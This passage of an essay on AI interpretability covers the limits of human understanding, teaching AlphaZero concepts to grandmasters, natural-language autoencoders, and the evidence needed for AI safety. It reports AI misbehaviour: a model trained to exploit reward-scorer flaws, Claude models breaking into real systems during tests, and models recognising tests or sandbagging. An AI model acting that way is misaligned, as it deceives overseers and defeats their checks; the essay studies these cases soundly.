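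Cheng also doubts that people and models could explain a model together, because neither can fully explain itself. But a person who studies a model isn't trying to explain a person. Despite the paper's title, Cheng thinks interpretability research is worthwhile because it can reduce the most dangerous blind spots and explain particular causes.

### What a team could conclude

The team with the puzzling neuron would need evidence about that neuron to call it inexplicable and take it off the list of unexplained parts, and none of these arguments provides it. Hendrycks and Hiscott give good reasons to doubt that anyone will write a short account of a whole model that also covers its edge cases, but there might be a short account of this one neuron. If Wolfram and Park are right, the team can't predict everything the model will do without running it, though it may still learn why the neuron fires.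 The hardness theorems are a reason not to promise to find the smallest circuit in every possible network, but the team is studying only one.

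## Could an explanation exist that no human can grasp?

Even if the hardness theorems turn out not to matter, and somebody finds the shortest correct account of the puzzling neuron, one that predicts every activation, the team might still be unable to use it. The account could consist of 4,000 conditions, each in plain English, with rules for how they all affect one another. Or it could be short but depend on an idea that no one on the team can form.

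An explanation of a neural network could be true even if no human could grasp it, because its truth doesn't depend on who is trying to understand it. Tools often help people work with explanations too long to hold in mind, so the philosophical case for permanent limits is mainly about ideas that humans might be unable to understand.

### Problems, mysteries and closed minds

In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, and *mysteries*, which they are not. Children learn a language quickly from patchy evidence, and Chomsky thinks they can do so only because they are born ready for languages of a certain kind, which would make other kinds hard for them. He supposes that our ability to form scientific theories has limits for the same reason. A rat can learn many mazes, but apparently not one where it has to turn right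 at every prime-numbered junction, and it would be strange if humans were the only animals without such limits.

The usual reply is that people can add to the abilities they were born with. At junction 8,191, a person with no pencil would probably be guessing, like the rat. With a pencil, they could divide by each of the 24 primes up to 89, get a remainder every time, and know to turn right. Chomsky can accept this and reply that the people who invented arithmetic had the same kind of brain, so their tools moved the limit but didn't remove it. That seems right, but it gives us no way to tell whether a particular question is beyond the limit, and the team needs to know this about one neuron.

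In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He argued that human minds are closed to whatever connects the brain with consciousness. He reasoned that introspection acquaints us with experiences and observation acquaints us with neurons, but neither acquaints us with both. Theories that explain what we observe in the brain only introduce more things of the same physical sort. McGinn thought that the connection might be quite ordinary, and obvious to another kind of mind.

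In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett objected to the comparison with animals, which can't understand many things that we can. He pointed out that monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't even understand the question. We do understand questions about consciousness, and we argue about what would answer them. This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute McGinn, since one can understand a question and never understand its answer. McGinn's argument is also hard to apply to our neuron. It depends on there being something that we can't find by observing the brain, whereas a neuron's contribution to a network's output is arithmetic, and researchers can observe all of it.

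In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys called a process *essentially epistemically opaque* to someone if a being of their kind can't know all the parts of it that bear on whether to believe the result. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each fragment of text. At one operation a second, a person would need more than 6,000 years to follow the calculation for a single fragment.

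Ten thousand people who never slept could do the arithmetic in about eight months. Somebody would then know each step, but together they would have only a long list of sums. Dividing the work extends what people understand only if the workers can pass on results that mean something by themselves. Mathematicians did this when they classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The classification takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and hardly anyone has read it all, but each author proved theorems that the others could use without repeating the work.

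Juan Durán and Nico Formanek replied to Humphreys in 2018 that we can justifiably trust an opaque process if we have good evidence that it is reliable. They may well be right, but a reason to trust a process doesn't explain it. A better reply for our purposes is that Humphreys's definition covers only the parts of a process that matter. If Strevens is right, most of the 200 billion steps don't matter for most of the questions we might ask.

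### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture the opposite. People already share some of a network's concepts and could learn others with effort or a good translation. *Alien concepts* are those that the network's computation depends on but that no explanation could make understandable to people. The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that people can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, and the weak principle is that they can understand most of it. Both principles assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and other tools. The conjecture concerns the general methods that networks learn, so a table of arbitrary facts wouldn't count against it.

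They say that they give no arguments for its truth, but they offer an analogy from Deutsch. Any universal computer can run whatever program another computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds, possibly including ours, are universal explainers in a similar way.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a person could carry out all of a network's arithmetic with a pencil, just as one computer imitates another, without understanding the network. Deutsch could answer that brains compute understanding too, so time and memory should be enough for that as well. But then people might be able to understand the network only if they had a million years and an enormous supply of written notes, which doesn't help a team with a deadline.

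Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field depends on the weak principle. If people can't understand most of what matters in a network, better methods won't help, and researchers who took up interpretability to improve safety should consider working on something else. If people can understand it, they can learn whatever machines discover. These are good reasons to hope that the principle is true and to find out whether it is, but they aren't evidence for it.

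A single important alien concept would refute the strong principle. To refute the weak one, someone would have to show that most of a network's important behaviour depends on such concepts. This seems hard to do, because a concept that nobody has understood yet looks just like one that nobody ever will. The principle also applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone does, a defender can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the network belongs to a higher class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations of networks to be hard to vary, but their own conjecture does badly by that standard so far, and they recognise that it must be stated precisely before anyone can prove it.

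### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some of the best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. It could have ended up with concepts unlike ours, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations.

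In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a less encouraging pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to 50–65%. They call the deeper representations alien. That word is too strong if it means that people could never learn them, because failing to find familiar concepts doesn't show that people can't be taught unfamiliar ones.

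In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first circulated in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach concepts from AlphaZero to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues looked for something to teach by recording the network's activations, for each position, along the continuation it preferred and along some that it rated lower. They then searched for a direction, using as few neurons as possible, in which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step. Suppose two neurons have activations of (3, 1) and then (4, 2) in the preferred continuation, and (2, 1) and then (2, 3) in a worse one. The first neuron is higher in the preferred continuation at both steps, so a direction using only that neuron would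 qualify. The second neuron is equal at the first step and lower at the second, so it would not qualify by itself. A direction that qualifies might represent part of the reason for AlphaZero's plan.

Many of these directions stood for familiar ideas or applied to just one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them:

1. They searched positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since any concept involved was probably one that the program had learned late.
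2. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
3. They tried to rebuild each remaining direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which eliminated another 27.1%.

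Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed the last two stages. Each grandmaster then attempted puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. The grandmasters received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
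| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%, but the sample was very small. The players did better on eight concepts, worse on two and the same on three. If the lessons had no effect and each change was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they call the result only a proof of concept. They also point out that the players might have learned to look for stranger moves. With the machine students, they checked for general improvement by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those students improved less. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

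The filters limit the conclusion even more than the small sample does. Schut and colleagues were looking for teachable concepts, so they discarded those that the machine student couldn't learn. If AlphaZero has alien concepts, they may well have been among the 97.6% they discarded. They also considered only concepts that correspond to a single direction. The experiment is some evidence that the best human players can learn *some* of a superhuman program's ideas, but we can't use it to estimate how many.

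It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn has advanced, but losing if it hasn't. The player who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. Yet Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common, so a grandmaster may have learned to use an idea that nobody can state.

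### New words and unreadable physics

Perhaps people can't grasp some explanations because they lack the words for them. Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, argues this with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They propose coining words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that machines need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations and precise enough to be informative. To show that the idea can work, they added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represented them. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied.

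These examples went in the easier direction, since people already know what length and variety are. In the other direction, a new word would let chess players discuss AlphaZero's idea without forcing it into an old category. Schut and colleagues also suspect that a truly novel concept may need its own term, because any description in existing words will make it sound familiar. But the players would still have to learn from examples when the word applies. Until they can do that, the word is only what Craver calls a filler term.

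Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the physicist Mario Krenn expects computers to produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He finds this unacceptable because he thinks physicists should be able to trace every result back to basic laws. He calls the prospect the "dystopia of future science", but thinks that tools, possibly including AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

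The grandmasters' method may not help much here. Science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and physicists would probably not be satisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues. Krenn's suggestion is promising for solutions that are merely long, but if a solution depends on an alien concept, at least one of the pieces will contain it.

### Asking a machine to read the activations

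Anthropic has built an AI interpreter for language models. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation and writes a text about it. The *reconstructor* receives only this text and tries to recover the activation:

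activation → text → reconstructed activation

Nobody knows what an activation means, so researchers can't check the text directly. Instead, they measure how closely the activation reconstructed from the text matches the original, and training rewards both copies for a closer match. If an activation concerned a rhyme for "grab it" and the text was about tax law, the reconstructor would have little useful information. The finished systems recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

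The two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some drifted into garbled text while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both copies on readable summaries from another Claude model. They also test for a code by paraphrasing the text or translating it into French, then measuring the reconstruction again. The score barely fell, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. However, the summaries were guesses. The other model had been asked to imagine what a language model would attend to in a passage, and some of its assumptions may remain in the copies' text.

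The reconstruction test doesn't eliminate invented claims. In one case, the verbalizer wrote that the input contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. A mistake like this can improve the reconstruction, because the name of a Korean chronicle brings the reconstructor closer to Korean history than no name would. Deleting true claims generally hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were invented. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training while the reconstructions improved.

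Researchers can catch these errors by reading the input, but they can't check a claim about what the model was planning or suspected that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur over neighbouring fragments of text, and they look for independent evidence, which they sometimes find. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. Well before the answer began, the verbalizer's texts repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker. The team therefore looked for training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and found some. The explanation was useful because people could check it without trusting the verbalizer.

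The team also tested the method by auditing a model with a hidden motive. Other researchers had trained this version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training documents said that scoring systems preferred this. The auditor had to find the common reason behind dozens of such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the method but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. Without the method, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

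This is a real improvement, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time, and they had help that they might not have in practice. The team applied the method to a layer where earlier research had found a feature for the hidden motive. At a later layer, the texts mentioned particular habits but not the reason for them. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had knowledge from the same training documents. When it named the motive, the answer could be useful to an auditor, but it may have come partly from that knowledge and not just from the activation.

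### Is the debt paid if only a machine understands?

Relying on a verbalizer takes out another loan of intelligence, in Dennett's sense, instead of repaying the first, because the verbalizer's ability to interpret activations is also unexplained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method can describe what an activation encodes but not the algorithm behind it, and that they can't tell which part of the activation led to a given claim. Even a perfectly accurate description would therefore not be a mechanistic explanation.

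A machine interpreter can do more to reduce intellectual debt in Zittrain's sense, which concerns risk. If an interpreter has a known error rate, people can rely on it sensibly without following its reasoning, much as they rely on experts. But researchers can measure the error rate only where they already know the answer, as they did with the planted motive, and it may be higher elsewhere. Experts can also question one another, whereas in the audit, the target, the verbalizer and the reconstructor all came from one model, and other Claude models served as the auditor and the judge of its reports. A blind spot they all shared could go undetected at every stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention, for example, that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other tools can detect it.

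People can sometimes check a machine's answer without understanding it. A verified proof that our neuron never changes any output by more than 1% may be all the team needs for safety, but the neuron is still unexplained.

The team could test whether anyone now understands the neuron by trying to predict its responses to new inputs without the interpreter's help. The grandmasters took a similar test when they attempted their last puzzles without AlphaZero's solutions. If the team succeeds, its members understand at least part of what the neuron does.

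If only the interpreter succeeds, and it does so using a description much shorter than a record of the neuron's responses and without simply running the network, the team knows there is a pattern to explain. A month of failed searching could not establish that. Researchers could then try to teach people the pattern with examples, new words and smaller steps. If people kept failing to learn it, the team would have some evidence that the explanation is beyond human grasp, not just undiscovered.

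## Is it inconsistent to demand more of AI than of brains and medicines?

Perhaps nobody needs to understand a puzzling neuron if the model works well enough. Patients trust surgeons who can't fully explain their own skill, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. If a good record is enough for surgeons and drugs, it seems inconsistent to demand an explanation of neural networks.

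Geoffrey Hinton made this argument on Twitter in February 2020, as *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* recounts. He asked readers to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" he asked. A ban would mean 100 fewer cures for every 1,000 patients, which is a lot to give up for an explanation.

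The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that we should ask who the other 10% are. Suppose one patient in five belongs to a group that was underrepresented in the training data, and the AI cures 70% of this group and 95% of everyone else. Its overall cure rate is still 90% (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 95). But if the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group should choose the human.

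The two surgeons may also fail on different tumours. Suppose the AI fails on the 10% with the most unusual shapes, the human fails on the smallest 20%, and shape is unrelated to size. If the hospital sent the large, unusually shaped tumours to the human and the rest to the AI, only 2% of operations would fail. These are good objections to relying on one average, but the hospital could meet them by keeping more detailed records, without explaining the AI.

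### Aspirin, lithium and asthma

The philosopher Alex John London made the comparison with medicine in 2019. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his examples of aspirin, which Zittrain also uses to illustrate intellectual debt, and lithium, which has stabilised patients' moods for half a century though nobody is sure why.

London also argues that relying on explanations can do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because a plausible theory predicted that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many expected to protect them. More of them got cancer and died than in the control group. London thinks a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation when we know little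 about causes.

London discusses a well-known counterexample. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. He replies that the network was right about patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose. That is fair, but somebody still had to notice the low scores and work out the reason for them, and they could not have done so from the accuracy figures alone.

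London's conclusion is narrower than Hinton's question suggests. He wants regulators to restrict each AI system to the tasks on which tests have confirmed its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. A chatbot that gives advice on contracts, chest pain and computer code has no list of approved uses.

Patients may also want more than a cure. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* objects that an opaque system deprives them of answers to important questions about their treatment. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes a related problem for doctors. A doctor who disagrees with a system and can't follow its reasoning has no rational way to resolve the disagreement.

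### Human reasons

Human decisions are less transparent than they seem. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes a researcher who says that lending decisions depend heavily on the first few seconds and on how much the lender likes the applicant. The lender may later sincerely cite the applicant's finances as the reason. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024), studies have found that what experts attend to often differs from the reasoning they report.

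Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of AI decisions, but think it should be the kind of explanation that people give one another. A judge who refuses bail owes the defendant relevant reasons, not a description of the judge's neurons. They therefore criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which opposed using any AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. They think this would keep the most accurate systems out of the fields that could benefit most from them, while human decision-makers in those fields would not have to meet the same standard.

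This argument assumes that the systems are more accurate. The Psychologist makes this point about researchers who say we "delude ourselves" that we understand human decision-makers. Someone has to show separately that an algorithm does better in hiring, healthcare and punishment.

We also don't simply accept the reasons people give. Warwick Business School points out that we cross-examine people, ask what would have changed their minds and check whether they are consistent over time, and proposes doing the same with AI. This should expose some bad answers. But in Anthropic's arithmetic example, the model reached the number first and produced the working afterwards. If that working was consistent and mathematically correct, cross-examination might never reveal that it came after the answer.

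In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill applies the same standard to people and AI and gets different results. He is willing to grant that AI is as transparent as people are, but objects that the hidden parts differ. Human thought is opaque in a way that is stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe, whereas AI systems change quickly and come from different data and different goals. A surgeon's unconscious, for example, won't lead to a decision to turn the universe into paper clips, a scenario associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hill says we shouldn't trust new kinds of humans with our decisions either, if they appeared as quickly as new AI systems do and might be just as indifferent to our welfare.

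Calling people "safe" overstates their reliability, and a model with fixed weights is in one way more stable than a tired surgeon. But Hill is right that we have far more experience of how people go wrong than of how models do. When we hire a surgeon, we rely on that experience as well as on the surgeon's own record.

### A contest in prediction

Some researchers want the field of interpretability to drop the double standard. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved for Ourselves* (2026) argues that no science has a mechanistic understanding of any living system as complex as a large model, and that we choose people for important jobs by their behaviour, not by scanning their brains. It also cites a correlation of 0.79 between brains and language models in next-word prediction as evidence that the two have a lot in common and should therefore face the same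 tests. This evidence is relevant to Hill's objection, but two systems can predict words in similar ways and still behave very differently when given power.

The paper proposes a Predictive Understanding Benchmark. Any method can enter, whether it looks inside the model or only at its behaviour, and the winner is the one that predicts best. There are four settings of increasing difficulty, and the decisive test is whether a method still works on a different model. Scoring rules reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they really believe. One such rule is the Brier score, which in its common form is the average of

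(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who is completely certain every time but right only half the time scores 0.5.

In a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, one method used a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of activations. The probe scored 0.501 on data unlike the data used to fit it, which is no better than chance according to the paper. A method based on the model's behaviour scored 0.104.

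This finding is a useful warning about probes but weak evidence against mechanistic explanations, because a probe finds a correlation between activations and an outcome without tracing any causal steps. The pilot also found that the ranking of methods changed from one setting to another. That is a problem for the view that a good record is enough, since a record also comes from particular settings and may not hold in others.

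A prediction contest could also undervalue ideas that prove useful somewhere else. The Transmitter cites David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who discovered brain cells that respond to lines at particular angles. Their work led to a general account of how brains detect features and later inspired the networks used in computer vision. A model that only predicted those cells' activity would not have given anyone that account.

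### What makes a process reliable?

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) turn their reply to Humphreys into a theory called *computational reliabilism*. They start with mathematicians, who can't examine every whole number but know things about all of them because they trust methods such as induction. Scientists can similarly trust a computer simulation if it is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, and not by luck.

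Since nobody can follow the process itself, the evidence for its reliability has to come from outside it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine and imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Its users would need four kinds of evidence:

- *Verification and validation.* Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
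- *Robustness analysis.* They check whether a result reflects something real or only an arbitrary choice in the model, such as a poor simplification.
- *A history of successes and failures.* They consider how well such methods have worked when people designed and ran them before.
- *Expert knowledge.* Cancer specialists judge whether the doses make sense.

A high score on past cases is therefore only part of what the theory requires. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its accuracy was about 95% on a collection of more than 1,850 identity photographs. When the scientists retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which gave them some reason to think it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because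 nobody has scientific grounds for inferring from facial features alone that someone is a criminal.

That verdict seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with defining a reliable algorithm as one that is right most of the time. Durán answers that reliability is a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. Then we need some reason to expect the success to continue, and with the face classifier that depends on what the network was responding to. Computational reliabilism lets us leave most of the steps inside a network unexplained, but we sometimes still need to know what the network is responding to. Durán and Jongsma themselves add transparency to the list of useful indicators, though they deny that it is sufficient.

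They also deny that a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a trustworthy system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both doctors accept the prediction and want to put safety first, but they disagree about which risk to take. A complete explanation of the network wouldn't settle that disagreement.

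### How far does the comparison go?

A drug trial tests a drug on people broadly like those who will take it, and the tablets sold later contain the same substance, though patients in ordinary clinics often differ from those in trials. The gap between testing and use can be larger with AI, because developers keep updating models and users keep finding new uses for them. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system for cancer care, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. A system's track record at one hospital may not apply to another, even if both use it for the same purpose.

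Records are also poor evidence about rare disasters. If a system has worked 10,000 times in a row, and future cases resemble past ones, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. A popular model might handle a million requests a day, so it could have this record and still fail almost 300 times a day. Humphreys has raised the related objection to reliabilism that a single error can be statistically insignificant and still very serious.

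Using one model everywhere makes some failures easier to find and others worse. The 80% cure rate of human surgeons is an average over many teams with different weaknesses, and each team may have too few failures for anyone to see a pattern. An AI surgeon is in effect the same surgeon in every hospital, so researchers can pool its failures, but every hospital will repeat the mistake until they find the pattern.

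Unlike a drug, software can behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. A language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to. Researchers first found Volkswagen's problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road, which shows that records from real use can expose cheating. It would be harder to expose a model that behaved badly only in situations too dangerous to stage, and an explanation of its internal mechanisms could then provide information that records of its behaviour can't.

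Finally, we can hold people to account. Surgeons have a reason to be careful because they may lose their licence if they harm patients. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain, and could do the same for AI. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* allows doctors to use an unexplained system when they can confirm its result independently, much as a writer can see that a spelling checker's correction is right. This works well when a simple blood test can confirm a missed diagnosis, but less well for a system like Hinton's surgeon, which is valuable because it succeeds where human judgement fails.

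Explanations can make such checks more effective. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with AI help. Those who got explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who didn't. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease cases, so the improvement apparently came from fewer false alarms. Hinton's question compares an AI working alone with a human working alone, but in many hospitals what matters is how well they perform together.

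### Using a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that we often don't have to choose between accuracy and explanation, because in many high-stakes uses a model that people can read predicts as well as a black box. Jessica Hullman, in *Not being able to say why you see a 2*, discusses a post by her co-blogger Keith that draws on this work. Rudin had entered a competition to explain a black box, but realised that one of many simpler models could do the task without one.

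Such models often exist because many different models of the same data can be about equally accurate, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. If there are enough of these models, at least one is likely to be simple. Keith recommends fitting several kinds of model to the data as a quick check. If they all do about equally well, a readable model probably can too.

This happens mostly with tables in which each column means something by itself, such as age, income or the number of missed payments. A commenter on Hullman's post was predicting which electricity poles and wires were likely to start fires. A simple logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the columns into a probability, did as well as a much more complicated model.

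Readable models match black boxes much less often on photographs, speech and text, because a single pixel or sound means little by itself. Zerilli and colleagues note that deep networks tend to outperform more readable methods, and Keith concedes that simple models still lag in some applications. Nobody has a readable model that can write software or hold a conversation as well as the best language models. Rudin's reply is strong for credit scores and other decisions based on tables of data, where accepting a black box may gain nothing. According to Durán and Jongsma, she would also exclude black boxes from medicine. Excluding them is harder to defend for reading scans if the readable model misses more cancers.

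The title of Hullman's post refers to Hinton's 2018 remark that people can't explain how they decide whether something is a 2. Keith agrees with the remark but thinks it doesn't excuse an unreadable model. We may never fully understand how people think, but a model is an abstraction, and we can choose one simple enough to follow. Hullman isn't sure about this distinction. A single artificial neuron is a simple abstraction, but understanding one may not help much in understanding a whole network. She also thinks people can partly explain how they recognize a 2. For example, they can say that it probably depends on their visual memory for written words, which suggests where to start looking if something goes wrong.

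Another reason nobody demands an explanation for the 2 is that anyone else can check it by looking at the digit. We have no comparable way to check a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend in five years.

### What the law asks for

EU law requires much less explanation than most interpretability researchers ask for. Zerilli and colleagues explain that the EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, and that a non-binding passage adds a right to an explanation of the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and lending. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it significantly affects them and they believe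 it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, on which this right depends. A bank could probably comply by telling an applicant that the system's score was decisive and that missed payments had lowered it, without explaining what any neuron in the system does.

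## Should safety research try to explain everything or only what it needs?

A rejected loan applicant needs an account of one decision. A safety team has to worry about everything a model might do, including in situations nobody has tried yet. The safety argument for explaining the whole network has five steps:

1. A model may contain a harmful mechanism, such as one that makes it sabotage its work whenever it reads a certain phrase.
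2. Tests may never set the mechanism off.
3. An explanation of part of the model may leave the mechanism out.
4. So anything the explanation leaves out could matter for safety.
5. So researchers have to explain everything.

People can easily underestimate the second and third steps. If the mechanism acts on one input in a million, ten thousand random tests have a 1% chance of including such an input, and a 95% chance requires about three million tests. If the trigger is a secret phrase chosen by an attacker, random tests will almost never include it.

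Averages hide the mechanism just as well. Suppose an explanation is perfect except that it omits this mechanism, which makes its predictions worse by 10 units of loss on the affected inputs. The average loss rises by

10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001

If the original model has a loss of 3 and the ablated one a loss of 10, the explanation still recovers 99.9999% of the loss. No real explanation of a language model recovers nearly that much. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of their small model, even the version that kept all the components raised the loss by 0.01, which is enough to hide a thousand such mechanisms.

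Serious misbehaviour can be very rare in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, so the company widened it to about 481 million. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Four cases are too few to visibly change any average over the whole collection, though they don't give a rate of misbehaviour, because in most of the transcripts the model had no chance to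 break into anything.

### From "may be missed" to "must be explained"

The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. A team can sometimes prove that a component it can't explain has too little effect to do harm. It can also limit what the model can do. For example, a bank can let a model draft transfers without knowing what each neuron does if two people have to approve every transfer and really check it.

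The fifth step also requires something that explanations can't provide. An explained component can still hide a mechanism, because its label may be right for nearly every input but wrong for the one that matters. The neuron for Colorado that also responds to tornadoes is a harmless example. Even if a team labelled every neuron in a model with 99.9% accuracy, the original argument would still apply. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues similarly that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require all of the model's detail, because a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer.

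Still, a model's behaviour can depend on whether it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. They might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, perhaps to improve their chances of release or to reduce the monitoring they face. In that case, untested inputs differ from tested ones in a way that affects the model's behaviour, so a long run of clean tests is weaker evidence than it would be for a pump.

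The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reasoned about the test they were taking but respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows someone is watching.

A partial explanation and tests that find no problems can't rule out a hidden mechanism, but that doesn't mean researchers must explain everything. How much a team needs to explain depends on how good its other evidence is and how much harm the model could do. Researchers who accept this still disagree about what to work on.

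### Useful without being complete

Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up on reverse-engineering whole networks in 2025, and one of the cases that impressed them came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour (roughly, behaviour that goes against what its developers intended) had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it while the model was running:

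new activations = old activations − strength × direction

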